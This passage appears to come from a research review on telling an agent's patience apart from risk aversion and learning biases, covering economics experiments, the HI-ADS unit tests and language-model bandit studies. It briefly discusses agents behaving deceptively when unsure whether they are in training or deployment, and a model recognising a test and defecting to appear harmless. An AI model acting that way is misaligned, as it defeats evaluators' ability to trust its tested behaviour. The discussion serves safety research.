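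| Target | Reward (equal chances) | Step at which it arrives | Risk-neutral | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 | **17.9** | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 | 8.2 | **4.6** | 3.7 |
| 4 | 20 for certain | 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | **4.2** |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

All three agents discount the future in the same way, but the risk-neutral agent goes to target 2, while the most risk-averse agent skips it and waits four more steps for a certain reward of 20 at target 4. An attentive experimenter could spot the confound here, because target 2's average reward is higher than target 4's and comes sooner, so no discount factor would make a risk-neutral agent choose target 4.

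The mistake is harder to notice when the agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward at step t a weight of 1/(1 + t). A risk-neutral agent that discounts this way goes to target 1, while one with λ = 0.5 goes to target 5. A risk-neutral agent with a constant discount factor above about 0.96 would also go to target 5. An experimenter who assumed risk neutrality and a constant discount factor would therefore conclude that the λ = 0.5 agent gives a reward at step 9 at least 69 per cent of its full weight, when it actually gives it 10 per cent.

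### Saving for an uncertain future

An agent that is unsure of its future income may save in case that income turns out to be low. Economists call this precautionary saving.

Suppose an agent receives 10 now and will receive either 5 or 15 later, with equal chance. It can save any amount x at no interest. Its utility in each period is the logarithm of what it consumes, and it does not discount the future. It therefore chooses x to maximise

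ln(10 − x) + ½ ln(5 + x) + ½ ln(15 + x)

At the best x, consuming slightly more now adds as much utility as consuming slightly more later is expected to add:

1/(10 − x) = ½ × 1/(5 + x) + ½ × 1/(15 + x)

This simplifies to 2x² + 20x − 25 = 0, so x is about 1.12. If the later income were certain to be 10, the agent would save nothing.

This agent looks ahead, since it gives up present consumption for the sake of later consumption. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would save nothing. But the amount this agent saves depends on the risk as well as its patience. An experimenter who mistakenly treated the later income as a certain 10 would infer a discount factor of 1.25 from the saving of 1.12, and would conclude that the agent cares more about later consumption than present consumption.

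The effect can also hide impatience. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent saves 0.70 when its later income is uncertain, but it would want to borrow 0.53 if that income were certain to be 10. Under this income risk, any agent with logarithmic utility and a discount factor above 0.75 saves something.

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about the reward itself. It can still be risk-averse about a resource, such as coins or fuel, if each additional unit brings less reward than the last. The agent above would behave the same way if its reward at each step were the logarithm of the coins it spent.

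Risk aversion alone does not always produce precautionary saving. In the standard model the agent must also be prudent, meaning that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls quickly at first and then more slowly as consumption rises. Logarithmic utility has this property. Under a quadratic utility such as c − c²/40, the value of an extra unit falls at a constant rate. The higher value of savings after an income of 5 then exactly offsets their lower value after an income of 15, so the agent saves nothing extra even though it dislikes the risk.

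Kimball and Weil (2003), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, explain why many risk-averse agents save. If an agent tolerates a given gamble better when it is richer, saving makes a later gamble easier to bear, so the prospect of the gamble makes saving more attractive. This remains true even if someone pays the agent just enough to make it indifferent to the gamble.

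The standard model uses one utility function to describe both how much an agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Kimball and Weil separate the two. If R is relative risk aversion and s is the agent's willingness to shift consumption between periods, and both are constant, the strength of the precautionary motive for small risks is

P = R(1 + s)

Logarithmic utility has R = 1 and s = 1, which gives P = 2. An agent with the same risk aversion but half the willingness to shift consumption has P = 1.5. In this more general model, even an agent with quadratic risk preferences may save as a precaution. The amount an agent saves thus depends on patience and at least two other traits.

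### How risk can hide patience

If the later reward itself is uncertain, risk aversion can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can take 1.5 now or wait one step for a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. With square-root utility and no discounting, it values these at 1.22 and 1, so it takes the 1.5. An experimenter who knew the odds but assumed risk neutrality would infer a discount factor below 0.75, even though the agent's is 1. If the 4 were certain, the same agent would wait, as it would with any discount factor above about 0.61.

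Concave utility can make an agent look impatient even when nothing is uncertain. In the earlier offer of 1 now or 3 two steps later, a risk-neutral agent waits if its discount factor is above 0.58. An agent whose utility is the square root of the reward values the 3 at 1.73, so it waits if its discount factor is above 0.76. If its discount factor is 0.7, it takes the 1, and an experimenter who assumed linear utility would wrongly infer a discount factor below 0.58.

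Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, found this effect in the adult population of Denmark by measuring attitudes to risk and delay together. Because people were generally risk-averse, the joint estimates of their discount rates were significantly lower than those in earlier studies. For example, someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year seems to discount at 20 per cent a year. If that person has square-root utility, the rate is about 9.5 per cent.

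This correction assumes that attitudes to risk reveal how people value different amounts over time, but other economists dispute that. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, asked 80 students to divide 100 tokens between a payment in a week and another four or eight weeks after that. Later tokens were worth 20 cents each, and sooner ones between 14 and 20 cents. In some conditions, each payment had only a set chance of arriving, decided by a die roll at the end of the session.

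If people maximise discounted expected utility, halving the chances of both the sooner and the later payment should not change how they divide the tokens. But 85 per cent of the students divided them differently when both payments had a 50 per cent chance than when both were certain. Andreoni and Sprenger also tested a certain sooner payment with a later one that had an 80 per cent chance, and compared the students' choices with those they made when these chances were halved to 50 and 40 per cent. The students put more into the sooner payment when it was certain. When only the later payment was certain, they favoured that one instead. When neither was certain, their choices came close to the theory. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that some apparent impatience comes from an attraction to certainty, because present payments are usually certain and later ones are not.

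Cheung (2015), in a comment under the same title, found that the effect disappeared when people chose from a list of prices instead of dividing tokens, and fell by half when one lottery decided both payments. With two independent lotteries at 50 per cent, splitting tokens between the dates cuts the chance of getting nothing from 50 to 25 per cent, so some of the students were probably spreading their risk. Miao and Zhong (2015), in another comment, found that separate attitudes to risk and to shifting consumption over time explained people's choices better than a special preference for certainty. But Reddinger (2025) found much greater bias towards the present when the immediate consequence was certain.

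These economists disagree about the cause, but their experiments all indicate that risk can change choices between sooner and later payments. The same problem affects measurements of language models' patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports answers to the same kind of 27-question money test that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues used. Claude and Gemini had a discount rate k of 0.0016 a day, compared with 0.013 for a human comparison group. At these rates, a payment 30 days away keeps about 95 per cent of its value for the models and 72 per cent for the people. The models may be more patient, but they may also answer as if the payment were certain, whereas a person would wonder whether it will arrive.

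*EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and a different amount after one month, six months, one year or five years, and works out the interest rate that best fits the answers. It also checks whether a model can follow a rate stated in the prompt, which helps distinguish a preference from an arithmetic error. But the test does not vary the chance of payment, so the rate could still include an allowance for the risk of not being paid.

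### Not knowing what time it is

An agent that cares only about the present can also avoid a later penalty because it is uncertain about when it is acting. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a variant of the button test in which pressing still gives 1 immediately, but the penalty of 10 falls on every agent after step 1000 instead of on the agent in the next episode.

An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press if it is myopic, because it will never face the penalty. If it doesn't know the step, it may itself be one of the agents that pay. Let p be the probability it gives to being past step 1000. Pressing is then worth

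1 − 10p

in present reward, and refraining is worth 0. The myopic agent refrains if p is above 10 per cent. For instance, an agent that considers itself equally likely to be at any step of a run should refrain if the run is longer than about 1,111 steps.

Risk aversion greatly lowers the threshold. Pressing gives the agent 1 if it is early and −9 if it is late. With exponential utility and λ = 0.5, a myopic agent refrains if it thinks there is more than a 0.44 per cent chance that it is past step 1000, so it would look far-sighted even if it were almost sure that the penalty didn't apply to it.

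The same post gives a second example, in which players are unsure whose action will count as theirs. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the game swaps the two players' actions, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each expect 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so even players who care only about the present payoff will cooperate.

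The post applies this reasoning to deception. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment may behave deceptively because it expects to gain more than it loses in its present situation. This would look like a sacrifice for the sake of deployment, but the agent might only be hedging because it doesn't know which of the two it is already in.

### When information reduces risk

Information-seeking and risk aversion can lead to the same choice, because an agent that knows more can avoid bad outcomes. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* examines this by simulating two foragers, one that maximises reward and one that maximises information. At each step, a forager can observe which of two options is currently correct or commit to one of them. In the main simulations, an observation is right 75 per cent of the time, a commitment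 wins or loses 100, and the forager has ten steps. The correct option may change after each commitment, and the feedback may be misleading.

Observing takes up a step that could have earned a reward, but it makes the next commitment safer. If the forager has no idea which option is correct and the feedback is fully reliable, a blind commitment earns 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. After one observation, the average rises to 50 and the standard deviation falls to 87. An agent might therefore observe to earn more, be better informed or reduce risk.

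When the correct option rarely changed and feedback was reliable, both foragers committed at every step, because committing earned reward and gave them more information than observing would. Their choices differed most when feedback was reliable but the correct option changed fairly often. With no discounting, the reward-maximiser usually earned more on average, by up to about a third of the reward for one correct response. But the information-maximiser had the higher ratio of average reward to standard deviation across a wide range of conditions.

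The second forager's objective does not include reward, so it can't have any attitude to risk in reward, though an experimenter might call it risk-averse after seeing it accept a lower average reward for a steadier income. The study shows that seeking information can reduce risk, but it did not include an explicitly risk-averse forager, so it does not show how closely the behavior of the two would match.

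Discounting increased the difference between the two foragers. With a discount factor of 0, the reward-maximiser stopped observing and only committed. The information-maximiser kept observing even though it valued only the information from its next action, and it earned more than the reward-maximiser in highly changeable or unreliable environments. A forager can therefore give up an immediate chance of reward, and end up with more reward, without looking beyond its next action.

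Changing the payoffs can help separate the motives. When the researchers made the punishment for a wrong commitment larger than the reward for a right one, the reward-maximiser chose to observe in more of the environments, while the information-maximiser's choices stayed the same. Doubling both the reward and the punishment would not change either maximiser's choices, but would make an agent with exponential utility more cautious.

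## Learners built to be short-sighted that still give up reward

A learner whose discount factor is set to 0 can still give up present reward for more later. The cause then lies in the training process, which may select among whole learners or bias a learner's estimates of each action's value. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced an early direct test for this behaviour.

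Krueger and colleagues worried about systems that improve their scores by changing the world they are scored on. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving readers away helps only later, so a learner that ignores later reward should have no incentive to do it. They designed two tiny "unit tests", named after the simple checks that programmers run on pieces of code, to find out which training methods produce learners that ignore later reward.

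### A prisoner's dilemma with one's past self

In the main test, the agent cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward depends on that choice and on its previous choice, which it cannot observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its reward by 1/2 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor γ above 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. A learner with γ = 0 fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

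The basic learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with γ = 0, and it learned to defect. Cooperating at one step adds 1 to the reward at the next, whichever action the agent takes then. If the agent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, this extra 1 strengthens defection nine times as much per choice as it strengthens cooperation, but the agent defects only one-ninth as often, so the two effects cancel on average. That leaves only the immediate gain of 1/2 from defecting, which pushes the agent towards defection.

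In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith compared this kind of learning to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. He was unsure whether an agent that started from a good position might still have its cooperation reinforced, because its reward would be better than it expected. In this test, that can happen by luck in a single run, but because of the cancellation, learning always favours defection on average.

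In the second unit test, a supervised learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0. Its loss is the squared error, so its best prediction at any one step is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the loss at the next step. Ordinary training also passed this test.

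### Selection among learners

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it scores them, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop to the same short-sighted learners and scored each on its reward at the last of the T steps. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations and with short intervals, which make selection more frequent. In the supervised test, they also began to accept a worse prediction now for an easier one later.

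One possible reason is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test this separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. The learners then cooperated in some settings, but only when T was greater than 1. That fits the payoffs, because a total over two or more steps can include both the gain of 1/2 from defecting and the later loss of 1.

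But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1 and selection used only a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous action. A learner that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, which is −0.05 for one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10 per cent of the time. Selection therefore tends to favour the more cooperative learner, because it probably cooperated at the previous step too, even though either learner would have earned 1/2 more on the scored step by defecting.

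They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one switches to always defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection copies it over a cooperator. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. Selection now copies one defector over the other, which changes nothing. If we follow the example further, both defectors earn −1/2 at the third step while the three cooperators earn 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors. A few steps later, all five agents cooperate again.

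Each of these learners is just one number, so none of them can plan. They do not choose cooperation for its predicted effect, so it is not investment in the sense of the first section. But where the outer loop adds up reward over several steps, training does reward the later benefit, and the episode is longer than the inner loop's discount factor suggests.

An outer loop does not have to be part of the algorithm. *Non-myopia stories*, a survey of ways an AI system might come to care about more than its current episode, notes that engineers also select among learners when they tune a training set-up and keep the best-performing version. Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than the direct pressure of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. That seems reasonable, since gradient descent makes far more adjustments than engineers have versions to compare.

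### The Q-learner that cooperated

The most surprising result came from Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of each action's value. In the version Krueger and colleagues used, with γ = 0, Q is the average reward the agent has received for taking that action. Their agent was ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so an agent that preferred to defect would still cooperate about 5 per cent of the time through random exploration. Yet in three of the five runs they show, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent.

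We can find the reason by writing out what the agent is averaging. Let c be the share of its cooperative steps that came straight after another cooperative step, and let d be the share of its defecting steps that came straight after a cooperative step. From the payoff table,

Q(cooperate) = c − 1

Q(defect) = d − 1/2

If the current action were independent of the previous one, c and d would be equal and defecting would look better by 1/2, which is the true difference. But an agent that usually takes its preferred action mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so c is larger than d. When c exceeds d by 1/2, the two actions look equally good.

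In the cooperative runs, the estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. By the formulas, about 93 per cent of the agent's cooperative steps followed cooperation, compared with 43 per cent of its defecting steps. Because both estimates were near −0.07, the average reward over all steps must have been too, which means that the agent cooperated about 86 per cent of the time. This agrees with the rate that Krueger and colleagues observed. If the agent's previous action had been independent of its current one, the same rate of cooperation would have given estimates of −0.14 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting.

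The bias sustains itself through a cycle:

1. While the agent is cooperating, it occasionally defects at random and earns 1/2. After enough of these rewards, defecting has the higher estimate and the agent switches to it.
2. Its first defection after cooperating earns 1/2, but each one after that follows a defection and earns −1/2, so the estimate for defecting soon falls.
3. In the meantime the agent rarely cooperates, so the estimate for cooperating still reflects the earlier period, when cooperation usually followed cooperation.
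4. When the estimate for defecting drops below it, the agent returns to cooperating. It loses 1 on the first step and then gets 0 per step until it defects again.

The agent gives no weight to later reward, but an experimenter would see it give up 1/2 on most steps and earn more in the long run by doing so, as an investor would. It does this because it has evaluated each action mainly in the situation created by repeating that action.

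Letting the agent observe its previous action would expose the error. The agent would then keep separate estimates for steps that follow cooperation and steps that follow defection, and in both cases its estimate for defecting would be 1/2 higher than its estimate for cooperating. An agent that cooperated to gain reward on the next step would still have reason to cooperate.

The effect was fragile. To obtain it, Krueger and colleagues started the agent as if it had just cooperated and gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −1/2. Because of this memory, a first real defection that earned 1/2 would raise the average for defecting only to 0. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of the full set of 30 runs led to mostly cooperative behaviour. In the others, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92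 for cooperating, a gap close to the true difference of 1/2. When the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, they still found cooperation.

The Q-learner never settled on pure cooperation. A proof by Bell and colleagues, summarised in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), helps explain why. It applies to learners that estimate action values in environments where the rewards depend on the learner's own policy. Such learners cannot converge to a policy that stops looking best once they adopt it. Pure cooperation is such a policy, because an agent that always cooperated would find, whenever it explored, that defecting earned 1/2 more. The Q-learner could therefore keep cooperating only by switching back and forth between cooperation and defection.

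### Reasoning about earlier selves

An agent might reach the same behaviour by deliberate reasoning, using the superrationality that *Open Problems with Myopia* describes for the button test. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent compares the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) with the reward for defecting after defection (−1/2), and so cooperates even though it cares only about its present reward.

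The Q-learner's averages reflect a similar correlation, but the Q-learner has no concept of an earlier self. It has to go through stretches of cooperation before its averages favor cooperating, whereas an agent that reasons about its predecessors could cooperate on its first move. *Non-myopia stories* points out that the first agent in a chain of such agents gains nothing by cooperating, since nobody cooperated before it. That agent might still cooperate if it thinks it may have had predecessors.

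The same post argues that short-sighted training would select against this reasoning, because an agent that defects earns more on the current step. The REINFORCE results support this for very simple learners. But this selection stops when training ends, so it would not correct a model that began to reason this way after deployment. Anyone testing a finished model for reward sacrifice therefore has to allow for this reasoning, even if the training algorithm was reliably short-sighted.

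### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to enter that copy. If there are more learners than steps in the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

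Under population-based training, a learner that cooperates now helps a rival and so lowers its own relative score. For the Q-learner, swapping means that a different learner took the previous action in the same environment, so that action is no longer linked to the Q-learner's current one.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in population-based training with only ten learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. With swapping, none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating.

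If context swapping stops a learner from cooperating, we still can't tell why it cooperated. A far-sighted agent that wanted reward only for itself would also stop if the benefit went to someone else. Swapping might not stop an agent that reasons about its predecessors, since the learner that occupied the copy before it might reason the same way.

The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. A recommender learned to predict which of ten types of article each of ten types of user would click on. Recommending an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users became more likely to return the more the article interested them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

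A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it recommends articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that selection favoured influencing users as well as predicting better. The simulation is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the unit tests, however, because it did not measure whether a recommender gave up accuracy at one step to gain it later.

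Context swapping did not significantly affect these changes under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The users had come to differ between copies of the environment, so a recommender that had adapted to one copy could be badly suited to the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, all copies have the same rules and differ only in the last action taken there.

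### What later work has added

Economists have since found a similar bias in studies of whether pricing software can learn to collude. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. When both defect, each learner's estimate of the value of defecting falls quickly. Its estimate for cooperating stays near the value it had when both cooperated, because the learner now seldom updates it. The learners therefore return to cooperating and the cycle repeats, much as it does for the single agent that plays against its past self.

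Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the effect disappears if the learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. A designer can arrange this by also giving the learner the reward it would have earned from the action it did not take. In the test against a past self, that information would show at every step that defecting earned 1/2 more.

The bias can also hide the value of a sacrifice. In *Learned Collusion*, Compte (2023) studied a single Q-learner in an environment with a good and a bad state that it cannot observe. In one version, cooperating always earns 0.5 less immediately but makes the good state more likely later. Always cooperating would average 1.75 per step, and always defecting would average 1. Starting from the bad state, Compte's learners averaged only 1.07 to 1.26, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. Their update rule can give weight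 to later reward, but because they cannot observe the state, it adds the same estimate of later reward to both actions and so doesn't help them tell the two apart. Such a learner could look myopic even with a high discount factor.

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger proposed applying the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. A tester could explain the payoffs in a prompt, but the result could depend heavily on the wording. He preferred to fine-tune the model in the test environment with reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated, he would regard that as fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous.

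That evidence would be stronger if the model kept cooperating through a long run of policy-gradient training, which steadily pushes it towards defection. If the fine-tuning used value estimates like the Q-learner's, the method itself might have produced the cooperation. Krueger also warns that a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to appear harmless.

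A language model may also cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes looking ahead from caring about what happens later. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game does better if it considers the moves that could follow, even if only the present prediction counts. A reader of Krueger's proposal doubted that researchers can yet tell a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is simulating. Another reader suggested running the test on material far from the training data, such as an invented language, where the model would have less to imitate.

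## What language models do when exploring costs reward

The plausibility of each rival explanation for a language model's sacrifice depends on how such models behave when trying something new means giving up reward. Many of the models that researchers have tested on bandits since 2025 settle on one option after a few rounds and stay with it. This makes directed exploration a less likely cause of a sacrifice, but it means the model may instead be repeating an earlier choice. Not all of the most recent models in these studies behave this way.

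### Rigid choice between two planets

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a space explorer who looks for gold on planet X or Y. Each prompt listed the results of earlier visits, and the model replied with a single letter. In the symmetric game, both planets had gold 25 per cent of the time. In the asymmetric game, X had gold 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. Each model played each game 200 times at each of four settings of sampling randomness, with 100 rounds each time.

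In the symmetric game the choice of planet makes no difference, and the models found gold about as often as expected by chance. But at temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the model. They almost always started with X. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9 per cent of the time.

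In the asymmetric game, this rigidity reduced the models' reward very little. At temperature 0 the models chose the better planet in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds, and Gemini found gold 74 times in 100, against an average of 75 for a player who always picks X. However, the models also tended to try the better planet first, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the better planet if it had been Y.

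Wang and colleagues explain the choices with a standard learning model, in which a player slowly updates the value of each planet and chooses between them by softmax. The fitted sensitivity to differences in value was 5, the highest the researchers allowed. Even at 5, a player who values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would pick the planet valued at 0 22 per cent of the time, far more often than DeepSeek switched. The model has no term for perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its result, though Wang and colleagues suggest adding one. Perseveration would explain DeepSeek's 3 per cent switching rate more easily than a strong preference for a planet that usually has no gold.

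### What the temperature changes

Raising the temperature usually made the models only a little less rigid. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek still stayed on the same planet after 85 per cent of its failures in the symmetric game. This can happen because, under the softmax formula, doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of the odds. A model that picks X 99.9 per cent of the time at temperature 1 still picks it 96.9 per cent of the time at temperature 2.

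Gemini was the exception. At temperature 2 in the asymmetric game, it switched after 51 per cent of failures and 32 per cent of successes, and its total fell from 74 rewards to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid replies, but only about 2 per cent of replies were invalid, which could explain at most about 2 of the 24 lost rewards. Most of the loss must have come from the switching. Gemini was choosing noisily, since it left the better planet after about a third of its successes, and there is no sign that it switched to gather information.

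Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that temperature acts on one token at a time, so when an action takes several words, a higher temperature may change how a model words the action without changing the action itself. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on a 500-round bandit, with 20 runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half | Choices that went to the best arm | Average reward |
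|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.414 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 0.414 |
| 1 | 85% | 13% | 0.422 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 0.518 |

At temperatures up to 1, the model nearly always committed to a worse arm. At 1.5 it no longer did, but it gave more invalid replies and still chose the best arm less often than a standard algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, which chose it 82 per cent of the time. If an experimenter lowers the temperature to remove random sacrifices, the model may therefore stick with whichever option it happened to choose first.

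### Commitment to one partner

Models show the same early commitment when they choose whom to work with. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked a model to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. Peer A was right 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

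Choi and colleagues ran this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to give nearly every question to one peer, and in many runs it was the worse one. Picking the worse peer is a minor failure, because even if the model had asked each peer 25 questions, the observed difference between them would have had a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. The concentration on one peer is more revealing, because it also appeared when both peers were equally good. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more widely than the others but still often settled on one peer. In a later experiment, where it could consult three weaker models, it chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

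A further test with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the model's difficulty was partly with calculation. When one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the model ended up favouring the worse one in 50 per cent of runs. This fell to 23 per cent when the prompt included the formula for an uncertainty bonus, and to zero when a calculator supplied the finished scores. Too little exploration is therefore poor evidence that a model is myopic, because a model might give weight to later rounds and still not work out that trying the other peer would help.

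### Training on bandits

Training can make models better at these games, but not necessarily by making them explore more. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of worked examples. The trained models had lower regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm). They performed about as well as standard bandit algorithms, including in games six times as long as those in training.

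The trained models were also greedier, in that they were more likely than the original models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Average regret can hide this. Suppose careful exploration loses 5 points in every game, while a hastier policy loses 2 points in nine games out of ten and 25 in the tenth. The hastier policy loses 4.3 points on average, so training on average reward would favour it.

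In one of their training methods, Chen and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 when its choice matched that of an algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, and 0 otherwise. This method is especially relevant to reward-sacrifice tests because the reward depends only on the present choice. A model trained this way may give up expected payoff from the bandit to try a poorly known arm, even though its training never credited that choice with later results. Unlike the models trained over several attempts in the meta-reinforcement learning studies, it would have learned to explore purely by copying. The trained models often did better than the algorithm they copied, because they gave up on an arm sooner after a few bad results.

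### Newer models err in both directions

The models in these studies are mostly small or no longer current. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran a simulated laboratory campaign with 60 measurements and had to nominate the best protein variant at the end. It could use each measurement to test a new variant or to recheck an old one, which was useful because the measurements were noisy. One set of candidates was synthetic, and two came from real experiments on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ.

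The table shows how much of the budget went on repeat measurements and the true value of the final choice. The best possible value is 8.76. The simple rule in the last row tries small changes to its best candidate so far. Karim and Keon tuned its number of repeats for each set.

| | Repeats, synthetic | Final choice, synthetic | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
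| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Too little exploration is therefore not a general fault of current models. Three of the five models spent most of their measurements on candidates they had already tried. On the synthetic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, often nominating a candidate after a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated more measurements than the simple rule on both sets, though its final choice on GB1 may have been slightly better.

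Only the final nomination counts in this task, so measuring a good candidate again earns no immediate reward, and a preference for such reward can't explain the repetition. Karim and Keon found that adding either a summary of past readings or a note on how the candidates were related changed the rate of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced the rate in all three models that repeated too much. These models seem to have repeated candidates because they failed to come up with new ones. That cause should be absent in a reward-sacrifice test, which names its options, but the two-planet game also named its options and the models were still rigid.

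### Names, signs and instructions

A model's exploration also depends on how the experimenter describes the options. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the arms had meaningless names, such as "f4tjo5", the models usually explored about as much as a standard algorithm. The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In the version that openly described a bandit, Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.16 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret rose less, from 0.15 to 0.27.

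Austin and colleagues also lowered all the rewards by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. This left the differences between the arms unchanged, but the models explored much more. The button test combines a small positive reward with a large negative one, so the minus sign alone could affect a model's willingness to try something else. Exploration also depends on the instructions. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), older models such as GPT-4 explored more effectively when the prompt told them to find out which arm was best than when it told them to pull the best arm.

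### Paying to try an unknown arm

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses a task that explicitly deducts reward for exploring. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play for 20 rounds. In each round, a copy can "exploit" a safe arm that always gives 10, or "explore" an unknown arm, with 8 deducted from whatever it gives. The unknown arm always gives 24, for a net reward of 16, but no copy knows this at the start. After each round, every copy learns the best reward any copy has found so far.

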